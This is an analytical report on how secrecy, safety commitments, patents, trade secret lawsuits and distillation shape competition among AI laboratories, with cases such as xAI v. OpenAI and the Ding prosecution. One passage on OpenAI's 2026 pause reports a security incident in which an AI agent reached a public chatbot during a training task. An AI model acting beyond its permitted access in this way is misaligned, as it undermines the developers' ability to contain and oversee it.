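The first commitment resembles the leader's behavior in the public-information model, where the leader takes more precautions when it can see that it is well ahead. It also has the same weakness, because learning that a rival is close would release Anthropic from the promise. In the private-information case, a strong team stays careful because it assumes that it is probably ahead, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead.

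Secrecy about capabilities could therefore prevent the first commitment from ever applying, and secrecy about safety measures could do the same to the other two. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.0 already left the company free to pause in such cases, and the April version only stated this more clearly. The changelog for later versions, up to July, lists no other change to the commitments on competitors.

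Anthropic's main argument for the new approach is that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A policy that links precautions to capabilities may encourage a company to understate what its models can do, even to itself.

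Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its system for managing severe risks from its most capable models, lets the company relax its requirements in response to a rival. When OpenAI introduced this version, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

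Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared. The clause could let one careless company lower everyone's standards. Its conditions are meant to limit this risk, and the duty to confirm the facts offers some protection against a mistake like the missile gap. But a rival's safeguards are hard to judge from outside, especially when the rival keeps its monitoring and internal tests secret.

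*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. A rival without such monitoring would avoid that overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to its 2025 announcement.

Companies sometimes slow down without knowing what their rivals are doing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026 to work on safety. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable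 standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks.

These pauses are evidence that companies don't always race when they can't see what their rivals are doing. But they don't show how much the lack of information mattered. The press has linked OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI might have paused regardless of what it knew about its competitors. It also had a reason to stress the drawbacks of pausing, because it cited the pause while arguing for common safety standards that would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

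## Patents: publication in exchange for exclusion

A patent discloses how a method works, but its owner can stop rivals from using it, so in principle patents could hold competitors back without secrecy. So far they have hardly restrained AI developers, partly because a patent owner can seldom tell which methods a closed laboratory uses.

### One training method, nine years

In July 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied to patent a way of training one model on several tasks in turn. A neural network that learns a new task tends to get worse at earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates which of the model's parameters matter most for the first task and changes those less when training on the second.

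The table shows this invention's path through the patent system. The European dates come from the European Patent Office's *Training Machine Learning Models on Multiple Machine Learning Tasks* (2023).

| Step | Date | What rivals could learn | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filing | July 2016 | Nothing | No restriction |
| Publication | Early 2018 | How the method works | No restriction yet, but a risk of owing royalties later |
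| Examination | Until 2023 in Europe, and past 2025 in the US | How broad a right DeepMind wanted, and the examiners' objections | As above |
| Grant | May 2023, in Europe only | The exact limits of the right | Use the method without permission where the European patent is in force |

Most countries give the patent to whoever files first, so an applicant that has filed can publish without losing its claim. DeepMind's researchers did this in December 2016, in a paper that called the method elastic weight consolidation. The paper explained how the method worked a year before any patent document became public.

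Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, unless a government orders secrecy. In the US, an applicant that gives up foreign protection can opt out and keep the application secret until grant. Once a US patent issues, its owner can claim reasonable royalties for use since publication, but only if the granted claims are substantially the same as the published ones. (The claims are the numbered statements that define what the patent covers.)

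Examination often takes much longer than 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) reports that half of the US applications filed in 2005 took more than 38 months to issue, and a tenth took more than 61. If the office then refuses the application, the applicant has given up its secret and gained no exclusive right.

DeepMind came close to this outcome in the US. In March 2025 an appeal board of the USPTO (2025), the US patent office, upheld an examiner's rejections and added a new one, on the ground that the method was an abstract idea. The board refused a rehearing in July. In September a senior panel removed the abstract-idea rejection but left in place the finding that the method was obvious given earlier work. Nine years after the first filing, DeepMind still had no US patent on the method.

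A patent in force binds even those who discover the method independently, though US law makes an exception for a company that had used the method commercially for at least a year before the filing. The patent office doesn't look for violations, so the owner has to find them, sue and prove its case.

A patent can also reveal less than a rival needs, because the applicant may keep secret the training data and the many engineering choices around the invention.

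### Eighteen months of progress

The usual estimate is that language-model methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, they improve about fivefold in the 18 months before a patent application is published. At the later estimate of sixfold a year, they improve about 15-fold. A typical application from 2005 took 38 months to become a patent, and over that time these rates would give improvements of about 32-fold and 290-fold.

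For a small refinement to a training recipe, the delay probably removes most of a patent's value to both the developer and its rivals. By the time rivals can read about the refinement and the developer can stop them from using it, the rivals no longer want it. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months supports this, since followers tend to match a capability well before a patent office would publish anything about it.

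Some older methods remain in use even as methods improve on average. Most language models still use some version of the Transformer, and Google's US patents on it could run until the late 2030s. Patents therefore matter most for the few designs that last, which are hard to identify in advance.

### Patent it or hide it

A patent application filed during a race reveals both that the applicant has made a breakthrough and how it works. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies when this is a good reason not to apply.

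In their model, two firms race to finish a product, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each can develop the product with an existing method or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and offer its rival a licence, or it can use the method in secret. The most the rival will pay for a licence is

F = (h − l)/(h + l) × (hW + c)/(2h)

where W is the prize, c is each firm's annual cost, and l and h are the rates at which a firm succeeds with the old and new methods.

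Suppose the old method takes four years on average, so l is 0.25. Finding the new one takes two years and using it takes one more, so h is 1. Each firm spends $1 billion a year, and the prize is $10 billion. If both firms have the new method, each expects a profit of $4.5 billion. A rival with only the old method expects $1.2 billion, so it will pay up to $3.3 billion for a licence. In the model, the patent holder can charge the full $3.3 billion, which raises its expected profit to $7.8 billion.

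Concealment helps a firm by making its rival waste time. A rival that knew it was behind and had no licence would do best to stop searching and develop the product with the old method. If it doesn't know, it keeps searching for a method the other firm already has, and its expected profit falls from $1.2 billion to about $0.8 billion. The firm with the secret expects about $7.5 billion, assuming it may keep using the method if the rival later patents it. With a prize of this size, that firm would do slightly better to patent.

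At a prize of $30 billion, concealment is worth slightly more than patenting, $24.2 billion compared with $23.8 billion. Concealment becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds $19 billion. Part of a licence's value to the rival is the development cost it saves, and that part doesn't grow with the prize. Kim and Poggi conclude that firms hide their discoveries when the prize is large and the law strongly protects prior users. When that protection is weak, a firm that conceals its method risks losing it to a rival's patent. In this example, firms patent whatever the size of the prize if a prior user's challenge succeeds no more than two thirds of the time.

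AI methods change so fast that few laboratories could show a year of commercial use before a rival files. That should make patenting attractive, yet the leading laboratories have become more secretive. The most likely explanation is that patent holders can't count on getting their fee. The model assumes they always get it, because a court would make a rival that copied the method pay the same amount.

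Suppose instead that the rival might copy the published method without getting caught. With a $10 billion prize, the firm would do better to conceal the method unless it expected to collect at least 91% of the fee. It would still need to collect about 68% if prior users had no protection. A laboratory that can't inspect its rivals' training runs would probably collect much less than that.

If patents worked as the model assumes, they would speed up the race. With these numbers, the product arrives after 18 months on average if the first firm to find the new method licenses it, and after 22 months if both firms keep searching in secret.

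### What happened when patent rules and rights changed

The best evidence on publication comes from a change in American law. The US used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Applications filed from 29 November 2000 became public after 18 months. Franco Modigliani and 25 other Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would discourage invention.

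Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with European applications for the same inventions. Europe already published applications at 18 months, so the European applications show what would probably have happened without the US change to 18-month publication. After the change, US patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that inventors duplicated less of each other's work.

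The laureates' fear doesn't seem to have come true. Companies whose patents had been slowest to issue, and whose inventions therefore became public much sooner under the new rule, increased their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure, or about 16 months of earlier publication. In the journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that the rule brought publication forward by about a year and a half on average, rather than the two years in their working paper. Licensing may have become easier too. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that companies in biomedicine signed licences about 10 months sooner after the change.

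This is encouraging for openness about methods, but a poor guide to what would happen if a government forced AI laboratories to publish. Companies could still avoid publication by not applying for a patent, and some could opt out. Citations also reflect what patent applicants and examiners knew, whereas AI researchers learn mostly from papers, code and colleagues. Earlier patent publication would probably have a smaller effect on AI.

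Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, examined exclusion instead. They used 1,357 decisions by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, and measured how often later patents cited an invention after the court struck down its patent. Owners fight hardest for their most valuable patents, so comparing upheld patents with invalidated ones would be misleading. But a computer assigns the judges at random, and some judges voted against patents three times as often as others. Galasso and Schankerman used this random assignment to separate the effect of losing a patent from the importance of the invention.

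After a court struck down a patent, other companies' citations to it rose by about 50%. The increase began two years after the decision, which fits new research better than a burst of publicity. It appeared in computing, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase was limited to patents held by large companies, and came mostly from small innovators building on them.

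AI resembles the fields where patents were an obstacle, because its products combine many methods owned by different companies. If large developers began to enforce their patents, small laboratories and startups would probably suffer most. The result is less informative about a race between large developers that can afford lawyers and have patents to trade. Cases that reach this court also involve unusually valuable inventions whose owners chose to litigate, while the owners of core AI patents have mostly not enforced them.

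Even brief exclusion can have lasting effects. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied the company Celera, which sequenced 1,682 human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera sold access to its data and required companies to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. These restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%, even though everyone knew the public project would soon release the same sequences for free. By 2009, diagnostic tests used about 3% of Celera's genes, compared with 5.4% of other genes sequenced in the same year. Williams also compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, to check that Celera's genes weren't just less promising.

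Celera relied on contracts rather than patents, so the closest parallel in AI is a developer that lets people download its model but limits commercial use. The effect on AI is likely to be weaker, though, because an AI developer can often find a different method that works nearly as well, while a researcher interested in one gene can't switch to another.

### Why patents have seldom restrained AI developers

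**US courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas**, and a training method is largely mathematics. In *Alice* (2014), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether a patent is aimed at an abstract idea. If so, it asks whether the patent adds an inventive concept beyond carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer.

The Federal Circuit applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programs television stations broadcast. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't enough for a patent, which has to disclose an improvement to the machine learning itself. Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) describes the decision as the first of its kind. Recentive argued that the ruling amounted to a ban on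 a whole class of inventions, but in December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

By then the patent office had moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, a panel removed the abstract-idea rejection of the DeepMind application in *Ex parte Desjardins*. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), Charles Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, told examiners how to apply the decision. The panel accepted that DeepMind's claims involved mathematics but found that they improved how a model works, because the model could learn new tasks without forgetting old ones while using less storage. An applicant must describe an improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognize it, not just assert it.

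Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (February 2026) reported that the patent office was treating AI inventions more favorably than it had in years. The law firm Fish & Richardson describes a later case in which the appeal board relied on *Desjardins* to reverse the rejection of an AI business method.

Courts don't have to follow the patent office, so they could still strike down patents it grants under the new approach. But *Recentive* and *Desjardins* both favor inventions that improve the model itself, so a laboratory with a better training method now has a reasonable chance of patenting it. The limit on abstract ideas was never a complete explanation, since Google got its first US patent on the Transformer in 2019 and another in 2020, both well after *Alice*.

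**Patent owners can't easily detect infringement.** A chemist can buy a rival's drug and analyze it, but a training method may leave no recognizable trace in a model's answers. Models trained in different ways can behave alike, and even someone with access to the weights may not be able to tell how the developer produced them. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, but the patent owner first needs plausible grounds for a lawsuit.

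This leaves developers that share their work more exposed than those that hide it. In 2023 FriendliAI, a startup that sells software for running language models, sued Hugging Face over a patented way of grouping users' requests. Hugging Face had published the code for its version, so FriendliAI could read it. The chip designer Singular Computing also sued Google over its AI processors, and the two settled during a trial in January 2024. Neither lawsuit challenged a frontier laboratory's secret training methods.

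Large developers have reasons not to sue each other. Most own many patents, so a company that sues a rival can expect a countersuit. Some have also promised restraint. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively, but it made an exception for anyone whose activities harm the company or its users, which leaves it considerable freedom to sue.

Open-source licences can bind a company more firmly than a general promise. Google released Transformer code under the Apache licence, which lets users of that code use the relevant patents. Users who bring a patent suit over the code lose this permission. Developers who wrote their own version don't get the same protection, but for years Google brought no public lawsuit against them for building on the Transformer.

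### Patents as a brake

Someone who wanted to slow AI could ask the owners of core patents to start enforcing them. The Transformer patent is the obvious candidate, since replacing the Transformer in a large system would be expensive. Google has already published the design, so enforcing the patent wouldn't reveal anything new to competitors.

Instead of refusing all licences, an owner could license only developers that test their models to an agreed safety standard and let outsiders check the results. In the 2013 race model, a minimum safety level of 0.5 cut the risk in one close race from 60% to 30%. If every serious competitor had to accept the licence conditions, they could reduce risk in a similar way without new legislation.

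The plan depends first on who owns the patents. Google competes in the race, so blocking its rivals wouldn't slow Google down, and it might use a safety condition to handicap them. A government or a charity could try to buy the patents, but Google would have little reason to sell them if they might be used against it.

Patents also apply only in the countries that grant them. By late 2025, for example, DeepMind's training method was patented in Europe but not in the US. A US patent on a training method wouldn't prevent a Chinese laboratory from using it in China. US law does restrict imports of products made abroad with a patented process, but courts have applied this to physical goods rather than information, so it may not cover model weights. A US patent on the architecture would cover more, because a company that ran the model on American servers could infringe it even if the model was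 trained abroad. The foreign laboratory could still serve the rest of the world, however. Anyone can read a published patent, so a new one would disclose the method to developers everywhere while restricting only those in the countries that granted it.

Rivals can also change their designs to fall outside a patent's claims. The original Transformer has two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. GPT models use only the decoder, so a claim that required both halves wouldn't cover them. Broader claims are harder to avoid but easier to challenge. The Federal Circuit struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of the decisions that Galasso and Schankerman studied.

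Even a patent owner that wins an infringement suit may get only money. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), US courts haven't automatically ordered infringers to stop. The owner has to show, among other things, that money wouldn't be adequate compensation and that an order wouldn't harm the public interest. Direct competitors have a better chance of meeting this test than companies that only collect royalties. But a court may ask why an owner that tolerated a rival's use for years now urgently needs an order.

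Royalties would do little to slow the race. A 5% royalty on annual sales of $50 billion would come to $2.5 billion. A royalty at that rate might deter a startup, but it is unlikely to stop a company that thinks winning is worth far more. If Google received the royalties, they would also help fund its own part in the race. A patent couldn't block a military AI project, because the federal government and its contractors can use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can only claim compensation.

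Safety conditions might still help a group of developers that already wanted to cooperate. They could pool their core patents and license them to anyone who accepted the same safety tests, which would put some legal pressure on companies that didn't join. But this would work only if the members were willing to sue, and OpenAI has promised to use its patents only in defense.

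## Trade secret law and staff who change employers

A laboratory that keeps a method secret instead of patenting it relies on trade secret law when an employee takes that method to a rival. Lawyers told Schliep (2026) that AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have little other legal protection for their technology. These lawsuits work fairly well against people who copy files, but do much less to stop people from using what they remember.

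### How a claim works

The main US trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue in federal court. Suppose an engineer discovers that training a model on its data in a certain order cuts the computation needed by a fifth, then leaves for a rival. Her old employer would have to prove several things to win.

An employer claiming a trade secret first has to identify it. "Our training process" is too vague, because the court has to separate what the company discovered from what everyone in the field knows. The employer would need to describe the particular order used in training and how it differs from published ones. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, a growing number of courts expect this detail in the initial complaint. That can be difficult for AI companies, which often don't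 fully understand why their own models work.

The secret must also have economic value because others don't know it. If a training run costs $500 million, a method that saves a fifth of the cost is worth $100 million on that run alone. Knowledge of what failed can also be valuable, since a rival that has it can skip those experiments. But a method stops being a trade secret if another laboratory independently finds it and publishes it.

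The employer must also show that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret, such as confidentiality agreements and limits on who could open the files. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool. The court dismissed her claim in January 2026 because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential, according to Mondaq's *Court dismisses trade secret claim*.

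The measures a company takes to protect its trade secrets must be reasonable, but they don't have to be perfect. When the US government prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, his lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents he took. The jury still convicted him, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

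Misappropriation is usually the hardest part to prove. The former employer must show that the rival acquired the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the secret improperly, or that the rival disclosed or used it without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery, spying, breaking a duty of confidentiality and inducing someone else to break one. A company can be liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, but hiring someone who stole a file isn't enough by itself to make it liable.

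If the employer wins, the court can order the rival to stop using the secret and to pay for the employer's losses, plus any gains the rival made that aren't already counted in those losses. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The statute doesn't let a court forbid the engineer to take a new job. Any conditions on her employment must rest on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what she knows.

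### What a rival may lawfully learn

Under the statute, independent discovery and reverse engineering are not improper means. If the rival's own researchers find the same data order, the rival can use it freely.

There is a good reason trade secret law allows independent invention. If a trade secret excluded independent inventors, as a patent does, companies could get a permanent monopoly without disclosing anything, and researchers could break the law by using a discovery they had no way of knowing someone else had made.

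Reverse engineering means working out how a product was made by studying it. A rival may buy a chip and take it apart, for example. It can learn much less about a training method by studying a chatbot's answers. (Training a new model on those answers raises separate legal questions.)

Employers also can't own an engineer's general skill, because otherwise she could never work for anyone else in her field. But general skill can be hard to distinguish from a trade secret. Recognizing that a training run is becoming unstable is a general skill, while the exact settings her employer found after months of experiments could be a trade secret. Her sense that one line of research is promising and another is a dead end is harder to classify, and it may be the most useful thing she brings to a new employer.

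In principle, the law protects a secret that a departing engineer memorized as fully as one she copied, but memorizing it doesn't leave a record, as a download usually does. This matters a good deal for AI because some secrets are small enough to remember. Nobody can memorize a model's weights or a whole codebase, but an engineer could explain a better order for the training data in a few sentences. Even if she tries to keep the secret, she may find it hard to suggest experiments at her new job without drawing on what she knows.

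She may also bring capability information, such as how well her old employer's unreleased model performs. The 2013 race model doesn't cover this kind of leak, which reveals only one side's position. Her new employer could relax or hurry depending on what it learned, and her old employer might not know that its rival had the information.

### Non-competes and California

An employer with a non-compete agreement doesn't have to prove what an engineer remembers. The agreement forbids her to work for a competitor for some period after she leaves, whether or not she took anything. If the period is a year, her latest information is a year old when she starts. By the usual estimate, language-model methods would have become three times as efficient in that time, so many of the small improvements she knew about would be obsolete.

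California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, so an engineer can leave one laboratory and start at another within days.

Courts in some other states allow a partial substitute for non-competes, the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a company argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she will inevitably use its secrets. California courts reject this argument. Beck Reed Riden cite *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. In another California case, *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), the court held that possessing a secret without using it isn't misappropriation.

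Changes in other states' laws suggest how much these rules matter. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a broader reform of competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce the agreements. The drop was larger for specialists. After Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, mobility rose by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%, according to *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022).

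Restricting mobility also seems to reduce innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared states that made non-competes easier or harder to enforce. An average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16–19% fewer patents over the following ten years. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because a company that expects its staff to stay may prefer to keep an invention secret.

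The evidence on trade secret law is more mixed. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) found that stronger state trade secret statutes were associated with higher research spending among large and high-technology companies. But *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) found that innovation suffered where courts adopted inevitable disclosure. These results are compatible, since a company may spend more on research when its secrets are safer but get less from it when it can't hire people who know what others have tried. The kind of protection may also matter, because inevitable disclosure can stop engineers from changing employers even when they have done nothing wrong, which a law against theft does not do.

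Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome a fall in innovation. If the rate at which methods improve, measured in logarithms, fell by 17%, the middle of the range for patents, methods would improve about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. This is a very rough guess, because none of these studies covers AI laboratories, and the effect could be larger in a field where a few hundred people know the best methods.

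### xAI's case against OpenAI

The most relevant test of the law so far is the lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of its engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. It sued Li in August, then sued OpenAI in September for allegedly encouraging the theft.

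Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. Even if the engineers had taken everything xAI described, the complaint didn't plausibly connect the theft to OpenAI. xAI pointed out that the employees had left around the same time, talked to the same recruiter over an encrypted app and downloaded files while negotiating with OpenAI. But it didn't allege that OpenAI had received the files, built anything with them or made a job conditional on getting them.

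xAI asked for six months to investigate further. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). This left xAI in a difficult position. The evidence of what OpenAI did with the information, if it exists, is mostly inside OpenAI, and xAI couldn't demand it through the court until its complaint was strong enough to proceed.

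The revised complaint alleged that OpenAI had encouraged Li to discuss his work at xAI. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI hadn't adequately shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and Lin wrote that if this were enough for a lawsuit, they could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

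Under the ruling, the person who took a secret may be liable while the company that hired them is not, unless there is evidence of what the company did. The ruling doesn't establish that OpenAI learned nothing from xAI's former staff. In a race, this leaves a fairly wide gap, because a candidate can describe a method in an interview without handing over a file. A wider definition of misappropriation would close some of the gap, but would also make it risky to ask an engineer what she had worked on.

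xAI had more success against Li himself. Early in that case, it got a temporary order barring him from any role at OpenAI until it had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew his job offer. As Beck Reed Riden point out, this success weakened the case against OpenAI, because Li never started work there and so couldn't have used xAI's secrets on the job.

xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records. OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. Lin refused on 30 September. According to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, she decided that the claims had failed but weren't objectively specious.

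### Proving that a model contains a stolen method

If xAI had cleared this first hurdle, it would still have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. A copied program may contain the original's bugs, which are evidence of copying, but a stolen training method is as hard to detect in a finished model as a patented method is.

Courts sometimes infer that a competitor used trade secrets from how quickly it developed its technology. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a new firm. Ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, the new firm demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said it couldn't have developed independently in that time. The firm had also put its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the code would need it to be. The court found this evidence persuasive enough to grant a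 preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided.

That argument would be weaker against a leading AI laboratory, because the leaders are probably only a few months apart. If a rival matches a capability within weeks of hiring an engineer, the engineer may have brought the method, or the rival may have been about to find it anyway.

### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI includes the kind of allegation that xAI's lacked. Apple sued on 10 July 2026 over secrets about consumer hardware, a kind of product OpenAI plans to sell. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice-president, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. It also alleges that Chang Liu, an engineer, kept his Apple laptop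 after leaving and used it to download confidential documents. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

In October the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents from its interviews with former Apple staff and let Apple question Tan, Liu and another employee under oath. But Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that he refused Apple's request for early access to OpenAI's research on batteries, power management and metal finishes. Such refusals matter in a race because if lawsuits gave companies easy access to rivals' research, companies could sue to learn their rivals' methods.

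The judge also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to have experts copy the contents of 14 employees' devices. Apple got this significant concession about three months after suing, without having proved its case.

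OpenAI filed its own lawsuit in November. According to Engadget's *OpenAI countersues Apple and accuses it of stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI accuses a former employee of returning to Apple and sharing details of product plans and suppliers. OpenAI also claims that Apple encourages its staff to keep company files on personal devices and cloud accounts. If true, this could help OpenAI argue that Apple didn't take reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

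Neither company has proved its claims, and a victory for Apple would be of little help in predicting cases about training methods. A court can compare two hardware designs or trace a prototype, but it would have much more trouble finding an idea about data preparation in a model that a thousand people helped to build.

### The Ding prosecution

Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding began uploading confidential Google files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software behind the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. While still employed at Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

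In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low.

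Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that five Chinese entities were sanctioned.

The case shows that prosecutors can convict an individual who copies files, even when they can't show that a foreign government was involved. But the conviction came more than three and a half years after the first uploads. A prison sentence doesn't erase what people have already learned from the files, and sanctions don't stop a company in China from using information it already has. The defense argued that there was no evidence anyone had used the material commercially, so it is unclear whether the theft helped a competitor.

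### What lawsuits do to a race

Lawsuits seem most useful for slowing the transfer of files. Early court orders can work within weeks or months, long before a patent office would publish an application. The final result tends to come too late. Almost nine months passed between the filing of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI and its second dismissal. In that time, language-model methods would have become about 2.2 times as efficient at the usual estimate of progress, or 3.7 times at the later, higher estimate.

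Trade secret lawsuits probably also deter some hiring, though the evidence is thin. Li lost a job offer, and other engineers may have noticed. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. But Apple says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, so the risk of a lawsuit hasn't stopped OpenAI from recruiting there. Individuals face a much greater threat than companies do. They risk prison, and a $1 million legal bill that is trivial for a leading laboratory could ruin them.

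Companies also have to spend more to avoid lawsuits. They may check new employees' devices, temporarily keep those employees off similar projects, or record how the company made each discovery. These precautions cost little compared with training a large model, so they are unlikely to slow the leading laboratories much. Small companies would find them harder to afford.

One argument for stronger trade secret protection is that it could help the leading developer keep a larger lead, which it might use for safety work. Protection may also reduce the need for secrecy inside a company. A laboratory that can't rely on the courts may let fewer of its own safety researchers see how a model was trained, and may be more reluctant to show anything to outside evaluators. Stronger protection would also raise the reward for research, although that could speed up the race.

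However, stronger protection might do little to preserve a lead, since rivals could still discover the same methods independently. It would also slow the spread of safety techniques, which researchers carry between employers as they do other methods. And it would make it harder for researchers to leave a laboratory they consider reckless, when the threat of losing them gives companies some reason to be careful. A US law would also restrain American competitors more than foreign ones, so it could widen an American leader's margin over domestic rivals while doing little to hold back a Chinese rival.

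The case for protecting code and model weights is much stronger than the case for restricting where people work, because stolen weights give a rival the capability immediately and a ban on stealing them does not harm honest engineers. Courts could make such a ban easier to enforce by appointing neutral experts to inspect a defendant's code and training records. An expert could report whether they contained stolen material without showing either company how the other builds its models.

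## Copying a model by training on its outputs

A company can copy some of a rival's capability by asking the rival's model questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. It does not need to hire the rival's engineers or take its files.

American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models this way on a very large scale. There is fairly strong evidence that this happens but little evidence about how much it has helped, and most of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

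### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer can train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The developer writes prompts that call for the skill it wants the student to learn, such as fixing bugs in code, and collects the teacher's answers. It discards bad answers, such as code that fails when run, and then trains the student to predict the remaining ones one token at a time.

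A developer that distills its own model can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to each possible word. If the teacher gave "therefore" a 60% chance and "so" a 30% chance, the student learns that both words fit. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced, so its student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

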